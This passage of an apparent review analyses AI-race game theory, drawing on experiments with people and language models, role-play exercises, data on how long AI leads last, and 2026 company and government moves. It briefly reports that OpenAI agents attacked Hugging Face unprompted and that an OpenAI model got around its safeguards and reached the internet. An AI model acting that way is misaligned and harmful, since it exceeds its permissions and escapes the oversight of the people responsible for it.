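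Of the other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 played Unsafe in 22% of the first five rounds and Claude Opus 5 in 33%. Opus 5's choices changed more with the level of risk than any other model's. It played Unsafe almost all the time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, and its overall average implies that it rarely played Unsafe at 60% risk either. Given the payoffs above, this is close to the best a pair can do at each level of risk if both players stick to one choice. But a model playing its own copy has an advantage that real rivals lack, because both are likely to respond to the danger in the same way.

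Low stakes may partly explain why people reacted so little. At the highest risk, two players who each play Unsafe 56% of the time average about 30 units, compared with 59 if both always play Safe. The difference is worth about 60p. People might be more careful with more to lose, although they might also race harder for a larger prize.

The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Some people would probably have chosen Unsafe anyway, since it paid more in every round. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the results do not show how people would behave if one player's recklessness could ruin both.

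### Does one player's recklessness spread?

Since their main hypotheses had failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For players whose own last move was Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002), which would raise a 50% chance to 65%.

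Players would behave this way if they copied their rival's last move, as some developers in the evolutionary models do. The result also suggests that a careful company may not stay careful if its competitors take more risks.

But the finding is exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for it after seeing the data. Checking many patterns will probably turn up some that are due to chance, so other researchers need to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the finding. The size of the effect also depends on the method. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a type of analysis that gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play. In that analysis, the coefficient was only 0.28 (p = 0.057), enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. Some of the larger figure may therefore reflect differences between pairs rather than responses to a rival's last move.

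A rival's last move can help predict a player's next move even when the player isn't responding to the rival. Pham and colleagues measured how much each feature of the game contributed to such predictions. The rival's last move provided 48% of the predictive power for people, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, 43% for Claude Opus 5 and only 4% for GPT-5-nano. But Pham and colleagues think Opus 5 was responding to the level of risk, not to its rival. The rival was another copy of Opus 5 that was also responding to risk, so each copy's moves predicted the other's.

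To find out whether recklessness spreads, researchers would have to control the rival's moves, for example by having people race against a computer that plays Unsafe in randomly chosen rounds.

### Are players who fall behind more reckless?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that knows it is weak takes less care because it has little to lose. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* that people behave similarly, but their results only partly support this.

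When both players had just played Safe, players were less likely to play Unsafe if they were further ahead. The coefficient for each step ahead was −0.296 (p = 0.048), which would lower a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 43%. But the effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis excluded each player's first move. It also seems to reverse for players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, since the coefficients for that case add up to +0.17. In a simpler analysis that assumes the same effect in every situation, a player's position made no clear difference to their chance of playing Unsafe.

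Unsafe play moves people ahead, so players who like to take risks tend to be in the lead. This could hide a real tendency for people to become reckless when they fall behind.

Pham and colleagues had the same difficulty when they ran races with three to five players, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20% of the time when it was in the lead and 33% when it was last, as the theory predicts. But when the prompt described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, the leaders played Unsafe more often (63%) than those in last place (50%). Pham and colleagues suggest that playing Unsafe most often had put those copies in the lead. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would separate this effect from any effect that being in the lead has on how they play.

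In these larger races, neither GPT-5-nano nor GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players grew. GPT-5-nano played it 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano played it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. This is weak evidence against the theories that more competitors make a race more dangerous, because Pham and colleagues ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and adding players also changed the payoffs in each round.

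### How much depends on the way the race is described?

Pham and colleagues' results suggest that language models are poor substitutes for people in race experiments, even when their average behaviour is similar. The researchers sorted the first five rounds of each player's race into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, but every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into just two. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about as often as people did (54% against 56%), but more than half of its races fitted none of the patterns.

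The models' play also depended heavily on their instructions. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of a company's executive from very cautious to very fond of risk, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A researcher could therefore make most of these models look responsible or reckless by changing a sentence. Among people, a measured taste for risk had almost no connection with how they played, but the two results are not directly comparable because the description works more like an instruction than a personality trait.

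It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 37% of those that required working out the current state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. Larger models may well do better.

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tested the effect of description on a larger scale. They used a language model to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each with the payoffs of one of six simple games. In one, the defence minister of a medium-sized state is negotiating with its main rival over autonomous weapons. The minister must choose between verifiable limits and rapid deployment while the rival faces the same choice. This scenario is a prisoner's dilemma,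 and Cobben and colleagues treat capability races in general the same way. Grok 4.1 Fast advised the minister to deploy rapidly, and Claude Opus 4.5 advised limits.

Cobben and colleagues had 15 models advise both sides in every scenario. The table shows how often their advice led to the best joint outcome across all scenarios of each type, including many unrelated to races.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
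|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 57% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |

On average, the models cooperated least in the prisoner's dilemma, where in theory a self-interested player has no reason to cooperate. The stag hunt results are more worrying, because the models often failed to reach the best joint outcome even though neither side would gain by breaking away from it.

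The differences between models are much larger than the differences between games, so theory alone is a poor guide to what a particular model will recommend. Theory predicts their choices much better when the story is removed. Given only the numerical payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, the models made the self-interested choice about 91% of the time on average. Many of them evidently respond to details in the story that the payoffs leave out, such as harm to other people.

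If governments start asking language models for strategic advice, an official who describes a rivalry as a table of payoffs may get more aggressive advice than one who describes what is at stake. But the scenarios provide no evidence about whether the real race is a prisoner's dilemma, because their text describes racing alone as the best outcome. Each scenario also involves only one decision, so a model cannot respond to what its rival does.

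### What brings about cooperation?

Cobben and colleagues also told six of the models that the two sides had some help in reaching a good outcome. A trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side helped most, raising the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points, from 62%. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points.

In chicken, contracts and messages made the worst outcome, in which both sides press ahead, more common. It occurred in 6% of cases without either, 26% when the two sides could exchange messages and 38% when they had a contract. This happened because a model that expected the other side to give way often pressed ahead itself, as the theory of chicken predicts.

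The mediator's success is of limited use as a guide to rival governments, because the models were told that a trusted mediator existed, whereas governments would have to find one they both trusted.

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed, players had to arrange cooperation themselves. Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams played states, such as the United States and China, and two played technology companies. Each turn, the teams chose their policies and divided up their research effort without knowing what the others were doing. Each team had its own way to win, but all the teams could also lose together.

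The 43 games took place between September 2020 and July 2024. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that cooperation was hard, and that it usually came about when a government took control of AI companies or formed a partnership with them. The Chinese team found it easier to nationalise companies, while the American team found it easier to form partnerships. Even after the teams had agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, they struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. Players who ran companies often emphasised safety when talking to governments but gave it low priority in their own decisions.

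These reports are consistent with the models in which racers need a common rule because voluntary restraint is hard to sustain. Other results fit the theories less well. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, whereas Armstrong and colleagues assume a single winner. And instead of accepting defeat, the side that had fallen behind often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system, much as Katzke and Futerman predict in *The Manhattan Trap*.

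It is difficult to tell how often the players cooperated, because "hard" and "usually" are the facilitators' impressions rather than counts. The facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Three facilitators ran all the games and regularly exchanged lessons, so their recollections are not independent.

The facilitators also strongly influenced what happened. They had designed the game partly to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI, and they decided on the spot how most actions turned out, including how safe an advanced AI system was. In the mathematical models, that is the probability of disaster, on which nearly everything else depends. A disaster in one of these games is therefore no evidence that a real race would end in one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators pushed the stories in particular directions.

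The players' choices are better evidence than the games' outcomes. For example, teams stole one another's AI models or research secrets in nearly every game, which suggests that informed people see theft as an obvious move in a race. But the players were not representative of the people who would make such decisions. They included university classes, think tanks, student groups and staff of AI companies, and five games took place at conferences of effective altruists, many of whom already worry about AI. At least 39 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so. Many of these players would have known the argument that races lead to conflict, and may have acted it out.

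## Does the real competition over AI fit the models?

Companies and governments have far more at stake than players in an experiment, so their conduct in 2025 and 2026 is better evidence about the real competition. It is also harder to interpret, because nobody can rerun those years with one condition changed, and most events fit more than one model. Some critics think the models' basic assumption is wrong because the competition is not a race at all.

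### The case against the word "race"

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, examined the risks of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race, such as corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They thought the race was at least partly real, because companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI.

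*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that talk of a race can start one by setting off a security dilemma between the United States and China. A University of Cambridge essay collection makes a similar point. Its contributors worry less about whether the race framing is accurate than about whether it could become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

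Whether speeches about winning can start a race depends on the game. Suppose a government in a stag hunt needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back. If the speeches lower its confidence from 80% to 60%, it will start to race even though nothing else has changed. In a prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would make no difference. The critics' argument is therefore strongest if the competition is a stag hunt, or if the speeches change what governments want. Vice President Vance, for example, has warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." A government that believes this has an enmity close to 1.

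Arbel and Tokson also argue that a leader gains little, because knowledge leaks:

- Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI used it to overtake Google.
- OpenAI said little about how o1, its first "reasoning" model, worked when it released the model in September 2024. But competitors now knew that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.
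- Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its models and train their own on them.

Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last. A few countries have stayed ahead in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making machines for decades, because these technologies depend on factories and skills that nobody can learn from a paper. AI companies need advanced chips, so part of their lead may erode slowly.

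In the AI market, Arbel and Tokson see few network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. Someone who switches chatbots loses very little, unlike someone who leaves a popular social network and loses touch with friends.

If Arbel and Tokson are right, a developer gains less by racing alone than many models assume. A leader that slows down alone may also lose less, since rivals that learn from it would have less to learn. This is an argument against putting winning above everything else, but it doesn't remove the collective action problem. Arbel and Tokson expect ordinary commercial pressure to continue, and companies can neglect safety to win customers next quarter as well as to win the race outright.

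### How long does a lead last?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table uses Epoch AI's figures to show how long leads have lasted and how far others trail.

| Comparison | Length |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's time as the best model, from March 2023 | About a year |
| o1's time as the best model, the second longest | Just over three months |
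| Median time at the top for a leading model | About seven weeks |
| Lag of the best open-weight models behind the best closed ones, since January 2026 | Four months on average |
| Lag of Chinese models behind American ones, since 2023 | Seven months on average, ranging from four to 14 |

(Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps control of it.)

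The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. This overstates the turnover among companies, because a company's new model can take the lead from its own earlier one. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, OpenAI's o1 followed its o1-mini, and its o3-pro followed its o3. Some changes may also be due to measurement error. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead from o1 by 2 points in March 2025, but the margins of error for the two scores overlap.

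The lag of open-weight models may be longer than it looks. Epoch AI also reports an average gap of 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's recent average of 14 points a year.

Even so, these figures fit badly with models in which a single winner keeps the whole prize, and better with Fudenberg and Koh's, in which rival firms keep earning side by side. Investors also seem to expect more than one firm to profit. On 18 November 2026 Google released a model that it said ranked first on an index of coding ability. The next day Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, the largest in history according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A company can evidently be worth a great deal without ranking first on every measure, although some investors may have been betting that Anthropic would win in the end.

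However, the lead can also change hands many times in a race that has a finish line. If the racers believe that the winner will take everything, short leads make the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model can take only as much care over safety as its lead allows. Seven weeks of progress is worth about 2 points on Epoch's index, so a lead of that size would leave little room for safety.

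The single-winner assumption is more plausible for countries than for companies. First place on the index has moved between companies many times since 2023, but Epoch AI found that every model to hold it was American.

### Could AI that improves itself make a lead decisive?

All this happened while people still did most of the research. If AI systems took over building better AI (recursive self-improvement), the leader's better model could help it widen its lead.

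Arbel and Tokson reply that this would require exponential growth, and that technologies usually show diminishing returns. They expect chips, factories and electricity to limit growth, and China may be better placed than American companies in some of these. Rivals would therefore catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves.

The reply is incomplete because a lead can become more valuable without getting longer in time. Suppose a follower repeats everything the leader does after a fixed delay. The table shows how many times as capable as the follower the leader would be, using invented growth rates and two of the delays above.

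| Capability doubles | Seven weeks ahead | Seven months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | 1.2 times | 2.2 times |
| Every month | 3 times | 128 times |

With fast enough growth, the typical lead of one American company over another would still be a modest advantage, but the average American lead over China would be an enormous one, even if China stayed only seven months behind. If growth slowed, as Arbel and Tokson expect, the advantage would shrink again. Even a large advantage in capability might not overcome a nuclear deterrent.

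Some evidence suggests that self-improvement has begun. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In November, METR evaluators found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If only one company had such help, its lead would grow by almost a month every month. But a Google manager also reported early signs of recursive self-improvement in September, and if several companies speed up together, none of them increases its lead.

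Public figures do not yet show progress speeding up. On Epoch's index, the frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024. But a few months of faster progress would be hard to see on the index, and companies may have better models that they have not released. The reply to the critics is therefore plausible but unproven, and the frequent changes of leader since 2024 cannot refute it.

### Does competition make companies less careful?

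In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing dangerous systems. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the revised policy, it need not pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

This rule closely resembles the behaviour of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which takes more care the further ahead it is. But a company that did not care about winning could have written the same rule if it thought less careful rivals would take its place. In that case, which is the Saviour's Trap, reducing the prize would not persuade the company to slow down, but evidence that its rivals were careful might.

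The two leading companies did slow down later that year, despite having close rivals. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that in September OpenAI temporarily stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one got around its safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that this came "at a real competitive cost".

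Anthropic went further in November, putting off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and pausing general releases of new frontier models. Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to the Straits Times. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

In a simple prisoner's dilemma, no company would do this, because holding back alone is never worthwhile. There are several models in which it might:

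- In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a leader slows down even if its rival does not, provided that the hazard is high enough. The July attack may have convinced the companies that it was.
- With private risk, as in *To regulate or not*, a company is careful because it would pay for its own accidents. A company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and lost customers.
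- In Gan's model, a careful lab gives up some speed even though its rivals barely respond. It just gives up much less than it would under a common rule.

The third explanation fits Anthropic's waiting period particularly well. The company now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If he thinks the longer period is right, competition is a likely reason why his company doesn't already wait that long. A more innocent explanation is that he describes the 14 days as a first experiment, which the company may extend.

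The delays also did fairly little competitive damage. Six weeks is a little less than a leading model usually spends at the top of Epoch's index. Amodei called it "very substantial", because leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. But smaller research projects continued, and UA.News reports that he admitted they would make up for some of the lost time. A company that had just sold shares also had reason to look responsible, though investors might equally have punished it for falling behind.

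Google did not visibly slow down. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals. Gan's model predicts this when a rival shows restraint, but the release dates are weak evidence of whether Google reacted, because it must have begun work on most of these models before it could respond to anybody's pause. To judge that, outsiders would need to know when Google starts its next large training run, which companies rarely announce.

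### Can good behaviour spread instead?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks competition can also make companies more careful, which he calls a "race to the top". When researchers choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice.

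Recent events give some support to the evolutionary models, in which developers copy whoever is doing well. In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. OpenAI soon made the same promise, and the White House accord later that month encouraged similar steps. But the Hugging Face attack had just embarrassed OpenAI and alarmed everyone else, so the companies might have invited evaluators even without Anthropic's example.

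A more serious objection is that a company's success spreads more than its safety practices. Amodei admits that the race to the top works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. If those practices are still far from adequate, he does not think the improvement justifies the faster race, especially since Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place.

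On the evidence so far, companies copy practices that slow them down only a little. There is no clear case yet of one company slowing down because another did.

### Would the companies rather slow down together?

Many people inside the AI companies say they face the kind of competitive pressure that the models describe. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but does not yet ask anyone to slow down.

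Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, common limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic could take only the first step by itself. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman accepted that putting safety first would mean giving something up.

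If these statements are sincere, the companies are not in a deadlock, but they could be in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on whether a company would still slow down if it knew that all its rivals had. Demis Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked this, which suggests a stag hunt, but nobody has tested whether he would.

A company also has a reason to call for restraint even if it would not keep to an agreement, because it gains whenever its rivals slow down. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) list competition, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles to acting on the September statements. They note that the leading startups could in theory slow down at any time.

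The proposals became more specific on 30 November. Amodei suggested that regulators should be able to block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. OpenAI proposed requiring developers to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of thresholds. Both ideas are close to Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, except that Amodei wants a law to enforce the pace. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he argues that a single non-compliant company could endanger the public, so he sees protection as a weakest-link problem.

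Companies may need a law because they know too little about one another to pace themselves. OpenAI writes that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals apply comparable standards. It has begun to publish its models' perplexity, which measures how well they predict text, as a step towards a common measure of progress. This may help regulators set thresholds. But rivals can learn from it only how capable OpenAI's models are, not whether OpenAI is holding back. In the race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness about capability can make a close race more dangerous.

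Evaluators working inside the companies could confirm that the companies are showing restraint without making their capabilities public. But according to thezvi, the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Arms inspectors face the same difficulty.

The companies might instead want rules that keep out competitors. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". According to an Axios article republished as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and that the approach would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for themselves. The objection about small models seems not to apply to the proposal, which according to Diario TI covers only companies at the frontier. The objection about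 compliance costs is fairer, since audits and risk assessments would make it more expensive for a new company to reach the frontier. But a company that only wanted protection from competitors would have little reason to suggest a waiting period, which mostly burdens whoever has the best model.

### A government that does not want to slow them down

In many of the models, a government that understood the danger would restrain the racers. But in late 2026, several racers were asking for restraint and their government was refusing it. On 29 September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise to police themselves. Ya Libnan reported that by the end of November there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

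The companies' signatures are weak evidence about their preferences, because a company might sign either as a first step towards joint restraint or to avoid binding rules by making them seem unnecessary.

Trump's position is clearer. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at a summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology and called it "almost completely good", though he added that it needed watching. These remarks fit the earlier example of a government that is less worried than its counterpart. If that example describes him, evidence of danger might change his mind, but better monitoring of China would not.

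A president who cites competition with China to oppose limits on AI may have other reasons for opposing them. Fast development pleases investors and companies that sell chips and data centres, and a president who wanted growth could oppose limits even if China had no AI industry. Race models would then explain his public arguments better than his policy.

The companies also differ in the restraint they want. Amodei considers a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants American companies to coordinate their pace while the United States limits China's access to chips. This is in effect a stag hunt between companies within a more hostile race between countries.

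The two races are hard to separate. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he puts the American lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, and Epoch's average is seven months. A delay of a year or two would erase that lead if Chinese companies kept their pace. Some of it would remain if export controls slowed them, or if they depend on American discoveries as much as Arbel and Tokson suggest. thezvi also doubts that Chinese companies would push the frontier much further after catching up. Nobody can settle this from past data, because American companies have never slowed down for long enough to show what their Chinese rivals would do.

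### What have the United States and China agreed?

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that the two governments were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents and expected to exchange methods for testing models before release (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

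A warning channel requires neither side to slow down. Two governments would want one whether their race is a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma or a game of chicken, because neither gains from a war that begins with a misunderstood accident. Setting one up shows that they see some shared risk, which most models of a race between states assume, but it is not evidence that either would keep to a joint pause.

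When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to Bessent. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes that China's official news agency reported Xi's call for AI to remain under human control. The agreement comes closer to real restraint, because armed forces that wait for a human decision may act more slowly than those that don't. But VOA points out that no written statement from the meeting includes it. Neither country could easily check whether the other's weapons required a human decision, so a state in a prisoner's dilemma could make such a promise and break it without being detected.

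The United States continued to restrict sales of its most advanced chips to China. Those restrictions may slow China down, but China did not agree to them, and a government that feared only a shared disaster would have less reason to keep its rival behind.
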